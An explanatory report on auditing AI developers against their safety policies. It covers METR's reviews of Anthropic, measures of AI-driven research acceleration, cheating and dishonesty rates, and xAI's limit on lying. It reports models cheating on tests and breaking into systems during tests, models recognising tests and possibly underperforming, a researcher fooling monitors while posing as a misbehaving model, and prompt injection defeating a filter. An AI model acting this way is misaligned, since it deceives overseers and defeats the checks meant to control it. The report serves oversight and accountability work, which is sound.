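Most of the tools auditors commonly use in other industries work well for checking an AI company's paperwork but less well for checking its models.

| Feature | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Access to non-public records | Needs adapting | Some records would help a thief or a rival, so auditors may have to work on the company's premises or devices |
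| Written criteria | Needs adapting | No detailed, generally accepted criteria exist, so auditors often have to start from the company's own policy |
| Sampling | Unchanged for records; needs adapting for models | An auditor can list every approval, but not every request that users might make |
| Surprise checks | Unchanged for offices and records; need adapting for models | A model may recognise a test and behave differently |
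| Repeat cycles | Need adapting | A company can change its models or their settings within days of an audit |
| Published opinion | Unchanged in form; needs rules on redactions | The auditor can state the scope, assurance level, conclusions and reservations as in other industries, but secrecy may hide much of the evidence |
| Auditor liability | Needs adapting | Courts and professional bodies have no settled standard for a negligent AI audit |

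Access is largely a problem of trust and security, and other industries have partly solved it. Companies planning a merger, for example, let a separate team examine their secrets in an isolated "clean room". Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admitted the comparison was imperfect. One difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners. Brundage and colleagues suggested that if a company withholds records without giving a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

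Sampling works best for routine tasks. If a company skips a required approval 10% of the time, a random sample of 25 cases has only a 7% chance of missing the problem (0.9^25). If the company skips 1% of approvals, that chance rises to 78% (0.99^25). That risk may be acceptable for expense claims, where a rare lapse does little harm, but one skipped approval for a dangerous model could matter more than all the others combined. Auditors should therefore check every major release and sample only routine decisions.

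A surprise test of a model requires secret questions. If the company keeps them, it can train the next model to answer them well. Brundage and colleagues recommended that companies promise not to keep or train on the questions without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also plant distinctive text among the questions and later check whether a model has learned it. Neither measure stops a model from detecting that it is being tested and deliberately doing badly.

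Annual reviews suit slow-changing matters such as a company's governance and safety culture. Brundage and colleagues proposed extra reviews after major events, such as a release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring for changes in a model's settings or behaviour. A favourable opinion would lapse when the conditions behind it changed. Deciding which changes are large enough to count is hard, because AI has no equivalent of the thresholds accountants use to decide whether an error matters.

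Auditor liability is the least developed of these features. National Law Review pointed out that the White House Accord imposes no penalties, names no auditors and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Brundage and colleagues proposed a nonprofit body that could inspect AI auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the one Congress created for company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. They also suggested that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing and would be easy to adopt before any law exists.

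### Does an audit of a weak policy help?

If a company sets itself an easy standard, an audit may certify only that it met that standard. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and argued that it depends on flexibility, a "strong argument" and ultimately trust, because Anthropic can change the contents whenever it likes.

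Version 3.4 is open to much the same criticism. Anthropic could publish its risk reports on time, share them with the required number of staff, conclude that the risk was high but the benefits justified it, and release the model. It could still pass a procedural review, as long as none of the commitments that depend on competitors' actions applied. Like an ISO 14001 certificate, the pass would mostly show that a management system exists.

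The policy's history strengthens the objection. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version contained, alongside the promise to pause, procedural commitments such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic still has the officer, so yearly reviews of the procedures could have reported full compliance throughout, even though Anthropic dropped its most important promise.

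Homewood and colleagues' partial answer is that trying to check a vague clause shows that it is vague. A reviewer can report that compliance cannot be determined and list the clauses that need clearer wording. The company can then replace "we may consult experts" with a statement of when it must consult them.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a review can expose problems in a policy, but that the company may respond by relaxing the rules. In its 2024 self-review, Anthropic found that its policy was ambiguous about how often it had to run evaluations. It clarified the interval and lengthened it from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. It also admitted that some tests were not designed to establish a safety margin the policy required, and the new policy replaced that margin with a more general requirement. Both changes may have been sensible, but they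 made the policy easier to comply with.

In another case the wording became more precise. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for automated AI research that referred to AI doubling the rate of progress. Readers noticed that this could mean either faster improvement in AI's abilities or more productive researchers, and in April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant improvement in abilities. In the current policy's example, a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows 9-fold in a year, so a doubled rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). An auditor can compare measured growth with that figure, but someone must still judge whether automation plausibly caused much of the acceleration. Anthropic revised the threshold again in July and acknowledged that it had been hard to define in practice.

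Compliance checks can find weak clauses, but the company decides whether to strengthen them. It has more reason to do so if the reviewer publishes a list of the weak clauses. In the minimalist package, outsiders might never learn that the reviewer found any clauses vague.

A company's compliance rate also depends on how reviewers count vague clauses. Suppose a policy has 40 clauses, and a reviewer finds that the company kept 25, broke one and wrote 14 too vaguely to judge. The company could advertise 96% compliance (25 of 26) by leaving out the vague clauses, much as the success rate for emissions targets looks better without the targets that disappeared. Counting all 40 gives 62.5%. Reviewers should publish how many clauses were kept, how many were broken and how many were too vague to judge.

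Outside reviewers should list every clause the company has loosened since the last review. Anthropic makes this easy by publishing a log of changes with each version of its commitments. For instance, the July 2026 log shows that a promise to give unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees replaced a promise to give them to all staff with regular clearance.

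## What have outside reviews of AI developers found?

METR's list of publications up to November 2026 contains five reviews of a developer's own risk assessment, all of them about Anthropic. In the two latest, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it found Anthropic's evidence on misalignment too weak to be confident in and thought Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. No completed procedural review of any developer seems to be public.

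### Low risk because of limited abilities

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The estimate covered models up to 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the estimate for METR in October, and their best guess was that it was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

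A misaligned model is dangerous only if it can do serious harm before anyone stops it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe. The combined risk is 0.1%. If the next model is ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe when misaligned, the risk rises to 1%, even though the chance of misalignment is still 10%. METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and may not hold for more capable ones.

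In its risk report, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that it had not missed severe, widespread misalignment. It cited its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to cause trouble, its examination of how it had trained the models in question, and its tests of their alignment. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

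Anthropic acknowledged some of the same problems, listing as limitations that models might recognise tests more often than it believed and might have stronger hidden abilities. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) described a related problem with alignment tests in general. Training may simply teach a model to do well on the tests, and a good score is then little evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

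METR also had doubts about the software that monitors Anthropic's models for misbehaviour. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Earlier in the year, a METR researcher had spent three weeks inside the company testing part of it. METR (2026) reported that the researcher, acting as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard to do, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. This conclusion depends on models writing down their plans where a monitor can read them.

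Limits on models' abilities are also becoming harder to show. METR measures tasks by how long they would take a human, and estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time. The Decoder reported that the result for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, was at the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. Only five of the 228 tasks would take a human 16 hours or more. Anthropic has other tests, but METR will need harder tasks if it wants to base future agreement on what models can't do.

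### When has AI research doubled its pace?

AI that speeds up AI research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has built safeguards for them. Anthropic's policy therefore has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained that a model crosses it if two conditions hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall abilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
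2. The automation of research, as opposed to something like extra computing power, is a plausible cause.

In the policy's example, its combined measure of computing power and efficiency would grow 81-fold in a year instead of 9-fold.

A threshold of this kind is an early warning, meant to trigger before the danger becomes acute. METR could therefore conclude in November that the July models posed low catastrophic risks but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic had reached a different conclusion in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

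The main public evidence comes from a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic keeps an index that combines its models' scores on many tests. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If each point on the index represents the same proportional gain in the policy's measure, a 1.9-times speedup turns 9-fold yearly growth into 65-fold (9^1.9), with an interval of 27-fold to about 470-fold. The threshold of 81-fold is well inside that range, so the estimate alone isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed it.

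The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period before October 2025, but the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the acceleration would be about 1.6 times instead of 1.9. METR warned that it might be overestimating the acceleration because Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow, or because the index favours tasks with checkable answers. It might also be underestimating the acceleration, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

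Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the productivity of researchers. Suppose better algorithms and growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, normally contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total:

(1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra used a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiments). Tripling that rate with no extra experiments takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and causes of the speed-up, Cotra estimated that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by 4 to 9 to double the pace, and by perhaps 10 today, because new ideas get harder to find.

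The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that, in informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average as without AI. This figure is close to Cotra's, but Cotra's is very uncertain and people are poor judges of their own productivity. An auditor who took the employees' figure as a measure of progress would greatly overstate how far Anthropic was past the threshold.

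### What METR learned from wider access

METR's review of Anthropic's previous risk report was based on less evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) found in May that the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model, but the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. It had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR objected more broadly that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

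METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the original report. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. This evidence was a reasonable basis for judging the model in May, but Anthropic could not have used it to decide whether to release the model.

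For the study published in November, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staffing and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees and met often with two researchers who work on measuring the acceleration.

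The unreleased models were needed to show that Anthropic's pace had changed by more than a single jump. thezvi observed that someone looking only at the public models could still argue otherwise. The compute records allowed METR to rule out another explanation, that Anthropic had been increasing its training compute faster than before.

METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that might stop the acceleration within a year. It found no evidence of significant ones, but it wasn't confident in this result because its view had changed several times as it got more detailed information. A review that ended after three weeks might have reached a different conclusion. According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

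METR's access was also limited. Anthropic refused a few requests for data, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR described its supply of information as "relatively narrow". Readers outside the company have far less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Cotra pointed out that the redactions included METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. Outsiders can therefore examine some of the evidence for the policy's first condition, but must largely rely on METR's judgment for the second.

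Mother Jones quoted a sceptic of rapid AI self-improvement who thought the published report "is missing too much". That is a fair reason not to treat the result as settled, but a weaker reason to dismiss it, because Anthropic accepted many of METR's conclusions despite having an incentive to dispute findings it disagreed with. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who gave that response, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

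METR read the public and private versions of the August risk report alongside the other data and said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", ETV Bharat reported.

### The missing procedural reviews

METR has not published a review of whether Anthropic, G42 (an Emirati developer with its own safety framework), or any other company followed its procedures. Another firm may have reviewed Anthropic's compliance privately, but without a published result, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has kept its promise to commission such a review about once a year. The closest public substitute is Anthropic's 2024 review of itself, in which it admitted to several lapses.

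Anthropic has disclosed a gap in its safeguards that an outside procedural review might have caught much earlier. It first released models with its biological weapons filters in May 2025, but The Next Web reported that the filters did not cover its contractors' chats until April 2026, after 133 million such chats. A reviewer could have found the gap by listing every group of users and checking the filter logs for each. A yearly review on a random date would have had an 11 in 12 chance of falling within those eleven months.

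Anthropic disclosed the gap in the August risk report, in the section on chemical and biological weapons. METR's two reviews covered other sections, so a reader who saw only METR's favourable conclusions about risk would have missed the gap, which The Next Web considered the most serious thing in the report.

### Reviews of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Outsiders have tested OpenAI's models and investigated one of its accidents, but METR's list includes no review of an OpenAI risk report like its reviews of Anthropic's. The closest equivalent is METR's assessment of GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. Besides testing the model, METR asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" about whether the test results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that the answers increased METR's confidence in the results. METR also used AI to read GPT-5's written reasoning,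 which revealed many cases of cheating on the tests and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming.

The checklist takes little effort and provides information that tests can't, such as how OpenAI trained the model, but METR was relying on OpenAI's word. In October 2025, METR also published its recommendations on OpenAI's risk experiments for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, along with OpenAI's follow-up.

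The most revealing outside work on OpenAI was METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, published alongside OpenAI's own investigation (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). Investigators of an accident have a definite event to reconstruct, so their findings are easier to check than an estimate of future risk.

Google DeepMind and Meta took part with Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's pilot assessment in early 2026. METR asked all four companies the same question in the same month, so the assessment came closer than any of the single-company reviews to the comparisons that nuclear operators make between their plants. xAI did not take part, and METR's list contains no review of xAI's safety practices.

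xAI's models do appear in public tests. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs the same tests on models from many developers and publishes the results. One measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks. The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Developer | Share of test runs with cheating |
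|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough to matter to customers, but Google DeepMind's two results show that a score applies to one model, not to all of a company's models. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings. The tests don't establish whether a developer followed its safety framework, since a company could break every promise in it and still do well on them.

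The uneven record also makes it hard to compare companies. METR has been able to criticise Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly because Anthropic wrote them and let METR read the private versions. As Mother Jones noted, outside access still depends on each company's policies. A developer that gives outside reviewers no access has no critical reviews to answer, much as companies that never reported on their emissions targets avoided bad publicity.

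### What the companies changed

Anthropic has revised its reports in response to reviews. METR reviewed its 11 February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then received a changed version on 3 March and reviewed that too. METR (2026) expected the public report to follow the new version. Anthropic also revised the automated research section of its February risk report, and METR published both an original and an updated review of it. In the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still thought the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

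Preparing for an outside investigation also led Anthropic to an incident it had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, its staff noticed a set missing from the earlier search and found a fourth incident there, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

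Specific defects are easier to fix than a weak argument about risk. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported several previously unknown weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. A company can fix such flaws without admitting that its models are more dangerous than it had said. METR also criticized Anthropic's evidence on misalignment that October, but it is hard to point to a change that followed. Anthropic has had little time to respond, and stronger evidence may require research that nobody has done yet.

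The August report discussed AI speeding up research before fully automating it, which METR had criticised the February report for overlooking. Anthropic may have added the discussion because of METR's review, or because the speed-up had become too large to ignore. Nobody can tell which explanation is right, because there have been so few reviews and there is no similar unreviewed company to compare with.

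Anthropic's response to the November findings was mixed. In that week's filing for its stock market listing, it said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. But when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 a few days later, it did not declare that it had met the threshold. thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic could not confidently deny the acceleration so soon after METR's estimate. The estimate was for a later internal model, but thezvi considered the two models reasonably close in ability.

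Until Anthropic declares that the threshold has been crossed, heavy redactions in its risk reports don't by themselves oblige it to invite an outside reviewer.

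## In what unit could an absolute AI safety target be stated?

METR and Anthropic could reach different conclusions about the same models partly because there is no agreed way to measure AI progress or AI risk. To set an absolute target, a company needs a quantity that outsiders can count. None of the obvious candidates in AI safety has all the properties that make a tonne of carbon dioxide a useful unit for emissions targets.

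### What a tonne of carbon dioxide provides

A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every company's accounts, so an auditor can total the tonnes from different plants and a government can total them across companies. Old fuel records provide a baseline. Scientists also know fairly well how much harm a tonne does. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated that every 1,000 billion tonnes warm the planet by about 0.45°C, wherever they come from.

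This makes it possible to calculate a global total and divide it. To keep further warming from carbon dioxide to 0.3°C, for example, the world can emit at most about 670 billion more tonnes (0.3 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000). Companies can still argue about their share, but SBTi can reject a target as too weak because it knows roughly what the world has to do.

The table compares a tonne with six quantities that a limit on AI risk might use.

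| Quantity | Same meaning everywhere? | Adds up across companies? | Baseline | Link to harm | Total to divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonne of carbon dioxide | Yes | Yes | Past records | Fairly well known | Carbon budget |
| Probability of catastrophe | Only with a shared definition | Yes, as an upper limit | No agreed estimate | Direct | Society could choose one |
| Expected deaths | Yes | Yes | No agreed estimate | Direct, but omits other harms | Society could choose one |
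| Incidents | Only with a shared definition | Yes | Depends on how hard companies looked | Unknown for catastrophes | Possible, but hard to justify |
| Benchmark score | Only on the same version of the test | No | An earlier model's score | Usually unknown | None |
| Capability level | No | No | An earlier model's level | Partial | None |
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | Past records | Loose and changing | Possible, but hard to justify |

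### Probabilities and expected deaths

A yearly probability of catastrophe is the unit closest to what the public cares about. Suppose a country limited the combined risk from its AI developers to 1 in 10,000 a year. It could allow each of five developers 1 in 50,000. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe can't be higher than the sum of their individual chances, so if each developer stayed within its share, the combined risk would stay within the national limit even if the risks were correlated.

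The developers would first have to agree on what a catastrophe is, because the meaning of a 0.1% probability depends on the definition. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this definition only partial credit because it should be more specific and OpenAI didn't explicitly link its capability thresholds to it. xAI's August 2025 Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025) set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its December replacement (xAI, 2025) adopted California's legal definition, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

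According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many developers estimate only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. If the baseline includes whatever other companies have already released, total risk can rise without any developer exceeding its limit. For example, if each new model is allowed to add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6 (1.1^10).

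Expected deaths, the probability of each event multiplied by the deaths it would cause, are easier to add and put frequent small harms and rare large ones on the same scale. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million people counts as 1,000 expected deaths, the same as an accident that is certain to kill 1,000. Many people would not treat the two as equal. The total can also depend almost entirely on a guess about the rarest event. If the chance in this example were 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths would rise to 10,000. A loss of human control that killed nobody would add nothing to the total.

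Either unit would work well for a target if anyone could measure it. An auditor can check a developer's arithmetic but has no way to measure the quantity itself.

### Incidents, test scores and capability levels

An auditor can count incidents because they are real events, but the count depends on how hard a company looks for them. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it was collecting transcripts for METR, and a developer that searched less would have reported three. A limit on incidents would therefore reward poor monitoring. It is also unclear how a count of small incidents relates to the chance of a catastrophe, because no one has traced how one leads to the other in AI, as nuclear engineers have for precursor events and core damage.

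An auditor can repeat a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and compare the scores. But scores for different models can't be added to get a total risk. If one company's model lies on 30% of test items and another's on 40%, the sum of 70% doesn't measure any risk to the public. Even an average would be misleading if one model had a thousand times as many users as the other.

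Most safety frameworks use capability levels. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) objects that capabilities are only the source of the risk. A model that could help build a weapon is much less dangerous behind good safeguards than when anyone can download it. Capabilities that are harmless separately, such as finding software flaws and working unattended for days, can also be dangerous together. The levels are ranks, so "High" is not twice "Medium". One company's "High" also may not match another's.

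### Training compute

Compute is the unit most like a tonne, because companies can count the operations in each training run, add them up, and use their records to set a baseline. Governments already use compute, but only to decide which developers a law covers, as California does with its threshold of 10^26 operations.

However, the link between compute and danger changes every year. If better algorithms triple what developers get from each operation annually, after three years a training run of 10^26 operations achieves what took 27 times as many at the start. A fixed compute limit would therefore allow increasingly capable models.

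Developers can also save compute by training a model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. xAI's December framework describes it as highly effective for quickly reproducing advanced abilities with far less computing power. And two models can use the same amount of compute even if only one developer has tested its model carefully. A compute limit would restrict scale and could still slow the whole industry, but an auditor who confirmed that developers had complied would know little about whether their models were safe.

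### How many tests would show that failures are rare?

If nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, a developer could try to limit the rate of smaller failures that testers can observe. Suppose a model has an unknown chance p of failing each task, and a tester gives it n independent tasks. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a perfect record would have had only a 5% chance:

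(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 10,000 tests and no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. A developer whose systems carry out 200 million tasks a year could still have 60,000 failures.

To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the model fails once. This is more practical for AI than for cars or reactors because a tester can run many copies of a model at once. At ten minutes each, 3 million tests would take 57 years one after another, but three weeks on a thousand copies. But copies don't help with events that nobody can stage. To show in this way that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 years of safe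 operation.

The formula also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. If 1% of real tasks are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails one in 1,000 of those, the true failure rate is at least 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the limit that 3 million tests without a failure seemed to establish. The tests must also be independent. Three million tests that only reword the same 1,000 scenarios might provide little more information than 1,000 tests, which could rule out only failure rates above 0.3%.

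People who want to misuse a model don't choose their requests at random, either. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that a filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions in an ordinary test, but 20% when the testers added a prompt injection, which is text meant to override a system's instructions. At the time, xAI's framework set a limit of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted questions. The limit didn't specify whether attacks counted, so even this fairly clear number left an auditor to decide which test mattered. (The filter was not the only safeguard, since the model could still refuse a question that got through.)

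### When models recognise a test

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models questions such as whether a session's main purpose was to get a useful result or to evaluate the AI.

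The researchers scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Some clues were obvious, such as a notice in one spreadsheet task that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the notice as a sign of a test, but GPT-5.4 classified the task as ordinary work.

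Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise tests when asked, which doesn't show that they notice unprompted or act on it. Evidence that they act on it is mixed:

- In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning decreased it, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026).
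- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing models' awareness of a test affected their safety-related behaviour, but by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model.
- The same paper cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects when they inserted or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of several openly available models.

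Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, which would make the results too pessimistic. An auditor who doesn't know whether recognition improves or worsens behaviour can't correct for it. Suppose a model passes 3 million tests, recognises 90% of them and is always careful in those. Only the other 300,000 show how it behaves when it believes the task is real, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million. The auditor would also need to know which 300,000 those were.

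Asking a model to write down its reasoning reveals that it suspects a test only if it mentions the suspicion. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model mentioned being tested in 9% of audit runs and acknowledges that it may have noticed more often. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can instead adjust its internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then made such adjustments until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators often lack that access. The same paper notes that one evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

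### xAI's limit on lying

xAI published a numerical limit on one form of misbehaviour. Its framework of 20 August 2025 required a model to have a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" before deployment.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures lying separately from factual error. It has 1,000 public questions and another 500 that the researchers keep private to detect models trained on the public ones. A tester first gives the model a reason to lie, for instance by asking it to write a misleading press statement. The tester then asks about the same fact neutrally, several times, to find out what the model believes. The model has lied if its first answer clearly contradicts that belief, but evasive answers don't count.

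xAI's limit was not demanding. In the results published with the test, only two of ten models lied on more than half of the questions: DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's own Grok 2. Six days after the date on its framework, however, xAI dated a model card that broke the limit by a wide margin. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

The card doesn't mention the limit. In it, xAI explains that the model is for coding and that it didn't expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did not "pose serious concerns". The limit made no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledges in the card that people could use this one as a general chatbot. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the risk of losing control may be greater for models that act on their own, as coding models do. That is a good objection,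 and xAI could have avoided the problem by writing an exception into the rule beforehand. As in OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, xAI introduced the narrower reading when it already had a model to release.

In November 2025, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but xAI's card lists it as a dishonesty rate, which means the model passed by one point. An honesty rate of 49% would mean that it lied on 51% of the questions and failed.

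With 1,000 questions, one point is less than the sampling error:

standard error = √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) = 0.016

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 3.1 points, so the result is consistent with a true rate from 45.9% to 52.1%. A model whose true rate was exactly 50% would score 49% or lower more than a quarter of the time. xAI would have needed about 9,600 questions to reduce the margin to one point. The 71.9% result was about 15 standard errors above the limit, so chance can't explain it.

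The pass could be defended if the rule covered only these 1,000 questions, but such a rule would tell us little about how often the model lies to its users. Grading mistakes add more uncertainty. The MASK paper reports that manual checks of 150 examples agreed with the automated grading in 86.4% of them. If most mistakes went in the same direction, they could affect the result more than sampling error does.

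xAI later changed both the test and the rule:

| Model | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | MASK | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | "Modified version" of MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

The last two results come from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The rectified version no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This change is reasonable because playing a role isn't lying, but nobody can tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from more honest models rather than the new grading. An auditor would also want the new model's score under the old rules, much as SBTi requires companies to recalculate their base-year emissions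 when they sell a plant.

The limit itself remained in the December 2025 framework but does not appear in its successor, xAI (2026), which took effect on 30 June. In the new framework, xAI promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm and to apply safety margins, but sets no numerical limit on risk. The Grok 4.5 card describes the MASK result as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The Grok 4.6 card reports that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for biological and chemical knowledge, but the framework gives no figure to compare with the model's 67.4% on a virology test.

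*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* had argued from the start that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That is largely right, so dropping the limit probably didn't make a catastrophe more likely. But the limit let outsiders see from two public documents that xAI had not followed its own rule. Very few promises in safety frameworks are clear enough to be checked this way.

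### How nuclear and aviation regulators estimate rare events

Regulators in other industries also set limits on events too rare to count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of about one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. American aviation rules require that a system failure that would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which in practice means about one in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers don't demonstrate this rate through test flights, which would take about 3 billion hours.

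Engineers divide a possible accident into steps and estimate each step from data. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 20 years, both backup generators fail in 1 of 1,000 such cases, and the remaining cooling then fails one time in ten. The chance of this accident is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 200,000 a year. Engineers make the same calculation for every other sequence of failures they can think of and add up the results.

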